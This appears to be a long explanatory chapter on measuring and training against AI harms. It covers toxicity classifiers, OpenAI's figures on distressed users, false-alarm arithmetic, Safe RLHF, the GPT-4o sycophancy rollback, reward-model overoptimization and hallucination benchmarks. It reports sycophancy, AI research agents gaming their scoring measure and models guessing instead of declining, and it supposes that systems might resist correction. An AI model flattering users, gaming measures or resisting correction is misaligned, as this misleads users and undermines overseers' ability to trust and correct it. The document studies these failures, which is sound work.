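No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but it too can change the model without users noticing. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma and keep them unchanged. Both models take a written policy as part of their input, so a school and a hospital can apply different rules. Whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as harmful, and two studies with different policies may not be comparable.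 Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both reproducible results and a clear statement of what it measures and the limits of that measurement. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it after it closes. They also acknowledge that Perspective's failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse.

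### OpenAI's measurements of users in distress

Rudeness is a mild harm compared with some of what happens in private chats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave figures for three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those involving suicide and self-harm, and those showing emotional reliance. OpenAI defines emotional reliance by signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

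For each kind, the company wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies, with advice from mental health professionals. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, for instance, the chatbot should respond to his fear without confirming the belief, and should suggest people who can help. OpenAI then estimated how common such conversations were and how often an updated version of its GPT-5 model followed the guides:

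| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per week with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies in an automated test, before and after the update | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

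The two suicide percentages in the first rows use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), an extract from an article in the health publication STAT, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 800 million, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The article argues that even if the percentages are imprecise, they imply that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress are talking to a chatbot.

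All the tests show improvement, but by different amounts. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The estimated drop in real use was 65%, and the clinicians' ratings showed a drop of 39%. Some of this difference is expected because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the previous GPT-5, and because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. But OpenAI used its guides to teach the model and to track its performance, and other language models did the automated grading. A model is likely to do especially well on a test that applies the rules it learned from. The clinicians' smaller figures probably better reflect what an outside expert would notice.

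City AM's *ChatGPT* called the update an "illusion of care", pointing out that vulnerable people among the hundreds of millions of users remain at risk. That seems too harsh for a change that clinicians also judged to be an improvement. Still, the figures describe only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether better replies helped the people who received them.

### When raters disagree

Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. If each clinician rejected half of the replies at random, any two would agree 50% of the time, and 71% to 77% is only about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If they rejected far more or far fewer than half, chance would explain even more of the agreement. DeepMind's raters agreed about as well on toxicity,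 scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Careful instructions can reduce this disagreement, but some of it reflects real differences between people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for otherwise similar people. At that ratio, if 40% of other raters would call a comment toxic, about 52% of similar LGBTQ+ raters would. A researcher who counts every score above 0.5 as toxic would then classify the comment differently depending on which group Jigsaw had asked.

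When raters disagree about a comment, the share who object is useful information, but a cutoff discards it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want future tools to report how much raters agree and to preserve differences between groups. The scores would then reflect disagreement more accurately, but a chatbot still has to send one reply, so its developer has to decide whose objections count.

OpenAI's 92% is the share of replies that an automated grader judged to meet the company's policy. Clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies, so the figure can't mean that any given psychiatrist would approve of 92% of them.

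### Why most alarms are false

Rare harms cause trouble even when everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,089 flags, only 90 are right, which is about 8%. This share is the positive predictive value that Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS. If *p* is the share of dangerous conversations, *r* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

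predictive value = *rp*/[*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. If only 1 item in 10,000 is dangerous, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, fewer than 1% of the original detector's flags would be right. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

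Counting is just as difficult. The detector flags 1.089% of conversations, almost eleven times the true rate. An analyst who knows its error rates can correct for this with the same algebra that Teo and colleagues used for image classifiers:

*p* = (0.01089 − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 1%, this gives the correct 0.1%. But if the analyst believes *f* is 0.9%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.21%, and at 1.1% it falls slightly below zero. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate is therefore as large as the rate the analyst is trying to measure. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change its reported figures, and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, so its 0.07% is best read as a rough indication of scale.

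The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next, as Green argued about risk scores. An unnecessary helpline number does a user very little harm. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, written after the launch of GPT-5, conversations in which someone appears to be planning to hurt others go to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police at that time, citing privacy. A detector whose alarms are correct 8% of the time could be sensible for choosing conversations for a person to read, but it would be a terrible basis for sending the police to someone's home.

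### The same words in different settings

Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous may be a worried parent, a nursing student or a person considering suicide. The words can be identical, so no classifier given only the question can distinguish these cases, however good its training data. Perspective was designed to score only the text, so it gave a slur the same score whether a bigot used it as an insult or a member of the group used it among friends. It also often flagged people who were arguing against hatred.

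Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, extend this to a general argument about misuse. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. An honest colleague could send the same message. The language model never sees the harmful attachment, so a developer could not stop it from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

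They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email providers, for example, already scan messages and block known harmful links. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal much more about intent than a single request.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the claim applies less strongly to bias and toxicity than to misuse, and they make exceptions for material that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures do belong in the model, and that developers should choose the best place for each one. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Distress falls between them because a chatbot often has some of the relevant context, such as a bereavement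 the person mentioned twenty messages earlier.

OpenAI has tried to use more of that context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one conversation to another for a limited time. In difficult test cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains on conversations where typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also tested whether the model refuses harmless requests, which is necessary because a chatbot could otherwise score well by refusing every request that mentions a painkiller.

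Giving the tool more context weakens the objection but creates a privacy risk. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a tool that uses information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation has to hold more personal data, often about the people a leak would harm most. Even then, it can't distinguish a user who never mentions the bereavement from any other user.

### Comparing one version with the next

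A score that is wrong about the level of harm can still be right about the direction of change. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly marks 10% of good ones as bad. If the true share of bad replies falls from 20% to 10%, the measured share falls from 24% to 17%. Both figures are wrong, but the improvement is real. With the same symbols as before, the measured change between two versions is

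*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*r* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂),

so a grader with constant error rates understates the change but never reverses it, provided it flags bad replies more often than good ones.

The classifier's error rates have to stay the same, though. Jigsaw changed them when it retrained its classifier without announcing it. Detoxification can also change them, because it removes whatever the classifier detects and leaves the harm it misses. Developers can guard against the first problem by running old and new models through the same test. The Astra system card does this, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its own. Guarding against the second problem requires new human ratings, as Welbl and colleagues showed.

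Under these conditions, a developer can use the scores to decide what to investigate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on 13 categories of difficult prompts. The share of safe replies rose in 12 of them, including self-harm instructions, where it went from 80.5% to 89.0%. It fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism, a difference small enough to be noise. OpenAI found a larger drop when it tested its voice model GPT-Live-1 against the previous voice system. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, although the score for self-harm rose from 0.89 to 0.96. OpenAI can't infer from this how many callers will become too attached to the new voice, but it does know to examine emotional reliance first.

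## Training a model under a penalty for harm

A developer who can score harmful replies can also train a model to avoid them. The standard training method rewards a language model for replies that people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a limit on harm, much as the lender adds a limit on the gap in false-rejection rates. Such training reduces the measured harms, but a model can also learn to raise its score without behaving better. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for that reason in April 2025.

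### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a number, with higher numbers for the responses people prefer.
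3. The language model answers new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
4. An algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)).

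If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, rising to 95% with a three-point lead. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, so the comparisons can show which response is better but not whether either is good enough.

Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure this distance with KL divergence, which compares how likely the model is to write a given response before and after training, and is zero if training has changed nothing.

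### A separate model for harm

When a model is trained on a single reward, raters have to weigh helpfulness against harm in one choice. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. The researchers therefore asked raters to judge the two qualities separately. Raters first marked each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

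The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness judgments trained a separate cost model. A limit on cost needs a fixed zero point, which rankings alone cannot provide. The safe and harmful labels set that point, because training pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

At first the researchers wanted every possible response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

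maximise E[*R*], subject to E[*C*] ≤ *t*.

Here *R* is the reward, *C* the cost, E the average over prompts and the model's responses, and *t* the limit. To enforce it, the algorithm trains the language model to maximise *R* − *λC*. The multiplier *λ* sets how much reward a response must offer to make up for one point of cost. As training goes on, the algorithm compares the recent average cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

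ln *λ*_new = ln *λ*_old + *α* × *λ*_old × (average cost − *t*).

In the last round of the study, the limit *t* was −3, the step size *α* was 0.04 and *λ* started at 1. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is two points over the limit. Then ln *λ* rises from 0 to 0.08 (0.04 × 1 × 2), so *λ* rises to 1.083.

This small change can affect which of two answers training favours. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a safer one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With *λ* at 1, both total 2. After the update, the totals are 1.92 and 2.08, so training favours the safer answer. If the average cost stayed at −1 for ten updates, *λ* would reach about 4. If the average cost had been −5, the first update would have lowered *λ* to 0.92, and helpfulness would have counted for more.

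Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts they had used to try to provoke harmful replies. Raters judged 53.08% of the original model's test responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's helpfulness ratings also rose, so it was not simply refusing everything. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would find the final model's answer more helpful than the original's about 89% of the time.

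The added prompts probably account for part of the improvement. But the researchers also tried seven fixed values of *λ*, from 0.01 to 100, and in GPT-4's evaluations none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier did. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a small 2023 model tested only on single exchanges.

Later researchers have changed several parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against harm as the model writes.

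### How this limit differs from the lender's

The lender's condition and the limit in Safe RLHF have the same mathematical form, and a developer can enforce either by raising a penalty until the model meets it. But the lender's error rate comes from records of who repaid, whereas the cost in Safe RLHF is one model's prediction of how people would judge a response. On test data, Dai and colleagues' cost models matched raters' judgments of which response was more harmful in 70% to 76% of pairs. Raters agreed with one another about safety only 67% of the time, and as with toxicity, some of that disagreement probably reflects real differences between people. A language model can therefore meet the limit while producing replies that many people would call harmful.

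The researchers also strongly influenced what counted as harm. They kept 70 of about 200 candidate raters after a test that required at least 90% agreement with the researchers' own answers. One of the 14 harm categories was "Controversial Topics, Politics", so a rater could mark an ordinary discussion of an election as harmful. The final figure of 2.45% also depends on this definition of harm.

The lender's error rate is also an average, but it counts every wrongful rejection equally. The costs assigned to responses differ in size, so many mild responses can offset a few terrible ones. Suppose 98 out of 100 responses have a cost of −3.5 and two have a cost of +15. The average is −3.13, which meets the limit of −3, even though two users received extremely harmful responses.

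*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) says a limit on average cost is often inadequate where rare, severe harms matter. It instead requires that, for every level of cost, the trained model be no more likely to exceed that level than a reference model is. The model in the example exceeds +10 in two responses out of 100, so it would fail if the reference model did so in only one. This rules out trading severe harms for mild improvements, but the requirement is only as strict as the reference model, and it still depends on the cost model to detect severe harms.

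OpenAI took a simpler approach to severity for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards safe help. GPT-5 was more helpful than the earlier model o3, and its remaining failures were less severe.

### The GPT-4o update

A penalty acts only on the harms that someone has included in it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

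OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

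The company had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because the test results were good, despite a few testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

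By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second account, on 2 May, it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

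Both accounts come from the company itself, and neither includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. They are good evidence that the tests missed the problem, but weaker evidence of how much each change contributed to it.

### Goodhart's law

The incident is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it directly. A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign of a good reply until training rewards the model for getting one. The model then learns whatever earns a thumbs-up, including flattery.

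Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), two and a half years before the GPT-4o update. They needed quality ratings for a great many responses, and collecting these from people would have been expensive. They instead used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and called its score the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices and tested what happened when they optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores.

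One way to do this is to generate *n* responses and keep the one that the smaller reward model likes best. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score changes by

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and is back where it started at *d* = *α*/*β*. Since *d* is a square root, this second point is four times as far from the original model in KL divergence.

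When choosing the best of *n* responses, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If quality peaked at the best of 20 responses, choosing the best of about 9,700 would give no improvement over a single response, even though the smaller reward model would score the chosen responses higher than ever. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to data with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Quality rose and fell similarly under reinforcement learning, but followed a slightly different formula.

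Random mistakes in the reward model don't easily explain the fall. Suppose its score were the true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed and equally spread out. A response that scored two points above average would then be, on average, one point better than average. Improvements would be half as large as they looked, but average quality would still rise with the score. The fall therefore suggests that the reward model also makes systematic mistakes, and that optimisation favours the responses it overrates.

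Adding comparisons helps, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, increasing the number 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would make the improvement only 40% larger. Both studies used a model in place of people, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human preferences.

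Researchers could locate the peak in these experiments because they had the gold score. A developer training a chatbot to be good for its users has no such score. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build a broader argument on this:

1. Training never fully achieves its stated objective, because data, computing power and the model itself are all limited.
2. The objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants, since nobody can write human preferences down completely.
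3. Under strong optimisation, what happens depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. If very large errors are rarer than very good behaviour, further optimisation still helps. If they are more common, the highest-scoring models are mostly those the proxy overrates, and optimisation can become useless or harmful.
4. Developers cannot know which case applies, because that would require a mathematical statement of what they want.

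They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how hard they optimise, for example by stopping training early. They worry most about systems that act on their own, which might learn to resist correction.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the GPT-4o update shows that ordinary tests can miss a serious failure. The third step rests on theorems about particular probability distributions, so it doesn't show that the harmful case is typical. Developers can also pause training at several points and ask people to judge the results, which gives them some warning before quality falls. OpenAI reversed its mistake within days, although Maier and colleagues would reply that a system able to resist correction might not allow this. Their proposed limit also leaves the original problem unsolved, since a developer who can't locate the breaking point doesn't know how early to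 stop.

### What training against measured harms achieves

The best argument against this pessimism is that training often reduces measured harms, including on tests the developer did not optimise for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the job of improving small open models. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and used the score to plan the next attempt.

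They worked on ten kinds of failure, with three to five benchmarks for each. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that training closed. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, for example, would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes neglect. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, not 50%. The best methods achieved the following:

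| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
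| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |

Each failure had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method outperformed the original model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to almost all of the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. Training on a single benchmark did not generalise this way, as Goodhart's law would predict. The contrast suggests that developers can weaken the effect by using several different measures of the same harm.

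This strongly supports training against measured harms in general, but not Safe RLHF's limit in particular, because the agents mostly used other techniques, such as training a model on its own better answers. According to the version of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, scores for following instructions also fell after training in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check for lost abilities did not flag these drops because its samples were too small to distinguish them from chance.

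In 39 of 1,601 attempts, the researchers caught the agents cheating on the measure, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from one.

The study also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the title with "well-characterized" is more accurate because the agents could work only on failures that someone had already defined and built tests for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to research whose success is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating such research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Some failures are also too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so an agent has no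 score to improve.

The agents reduced sycophancy, the failure in the GPT-4o update, less than any other failure. The percentages are only roughly comparable, though, because each failure had its own benchmarks and often a different model. Sycophancy was already well characterised by April 2025. One of the study's sycophancy benchmarks dates from 2023, but OpenAI began making sycophancy tests part of its launch process only after withdrawing the update.

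## False statements: lower bounds and statistical guarantees

Hallucination was one of the ten failures that AI agents at Anthropic reduced through training, and their best method closed 40% of the gap. How much further developers can reduce it depends partly on mathematical limits. A 2023 theorem shows that a certain kind of language model must state falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if all its training data is true. Yet a filter published a few months later can keep false claims out of a chosen percentage of a model's answers. The two results are compatible because the filter can delete doubtful claims, whereas the theorem concerns models that write as freely as the people whose text they learned from.

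### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved their theorem for calibrated models. As with risk scores, calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. The statements that a calibrated language model makes with a given probability appear in ordinary text, on average, with that same probability. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

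The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training data are ten posts of this kind. One fact appears three times, another twice, and five more once each, so half of the posts contain a fact that appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about half of new posts would contain a fact missing from the data.

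A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to lunches that weren't in its training data. It has no way to distinguish the ones that took place from the ones that didn't, and false combinations of person, food and restaurant vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly every new lunch it generates is fictional, so it hallucinates about half the time.

In the exact version, *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents *n*. With a probability of at least 99%,

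hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*.

Ten posts are too few for this formula because its last term alone would be 2.2. With a million posts in the same proportions, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 50% − 0.03% − 0.7% of the time, or about 49%.

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that only repeated its training posts would never state a falsehood, but it would give all of its probability to facts that make up only half of ordinary posts. Its miscalibration would therefore be at least about 0.5, which would reduce the lower bound on its rate of false statements to zero.

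The proof also assumes that:

- the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and each contains at most one fact, which is true;
- possible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts;
- given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and would be equally common on average;
- the model writes without a prompt.

Assuming perfect training data makes the result stronger, because it rules out the explanation that models repeat other people's mistakes. Weakening the assumption about unseen statements, however, can remove the minimum. If these statements are equally likely to be true but might not be equally common, the term containing 300 has to be multiplied by *n*. In the example, that would subtract 300 from a rate that can't exceed 1, so there would be no minimum. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, also points out that this version guarantees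 nothing once the training data are large enough.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. They constructed a nearly calibrated model that picks an unseen statement at random with probability *M* and otherwise repeats a fact from its training data. This model would work very poorly as a chatbot, but it hallucinates with probability at most *M*.

The minimum depends on the kind of fact. Details from the minutes of a public meeting may appear only once on the web. Differential privacy, which limits what a model can learn from any one record, would make such facts even harder to learn. References to published papers usually appear many times, and the answers to sums follow from rules, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to get either wrong. It therefore doesn't explain the papers that a chatbot attributed to Michael Kearns. Kalai and Vempala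 suggest that such errors may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

They also acknowledge that calibration, as they define it, is impractical to measure for many models, and that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower for real text, where one document can contain several facts. The theorem therefore explains one cause of hallucination better than it predicts any particular chatbot's error rate.

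### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them, which is easier. A language model can recognise true statements by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate on a recognition test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid answers to errors. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore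 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes. For arbitrary facts, this gives the same minimum as before. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model that has just finished pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

The comparison also covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

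After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful and accurate, and they could also teach it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero.

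A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is positive only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the test should therefore set

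*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 50%, three points at 75% and nine points at 90%. (The paper prints two points for 75%, but its formula gives three.) With the three-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

Consider two models that both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right:

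| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Most 2025 rankings would have put the guessing model first. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the makers of established benchmarks to add a penalty and state the threshold in the instructions. They think another specialised hallucination test would have little effect while the main rankings still reward guessing.

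Somebody still has to choose the threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it does, but that harm varies with the use and the user, so they would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the test states it. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the stated one. Their argument that the new scoring would reduce hallucination is theoretical, since they did not train a model under it to test this.

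A developer can still build a model that declines to answer. "I don't know" counts as a valid reply in the 2025 theorem, so a model that always gives it makes no errors. Such a model is badly calibrated, though, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme case, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. Right-or-wrong tests don't make guessing inevitable either, since a developer can accept a lower score.

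### How often models guess

Some test makers now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has a net score that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the penalty is one point and the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50%. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. One question is in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

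The firm also publishes a hallucination rate for each model:

wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is only 4%.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the test, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate must be about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining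 most questions, and a user who needs answers may prefer a model that guesses more but also answers more questions correctly.

Companies also use the term for other measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later the same day. Those numbers are comparable with the benchmark's only if they come from the same kind of test.

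Still, the spread between models supports the view that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict a low rate. Among Google's own models, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the older figures aren't strictly comparable with the 4%, but this change seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

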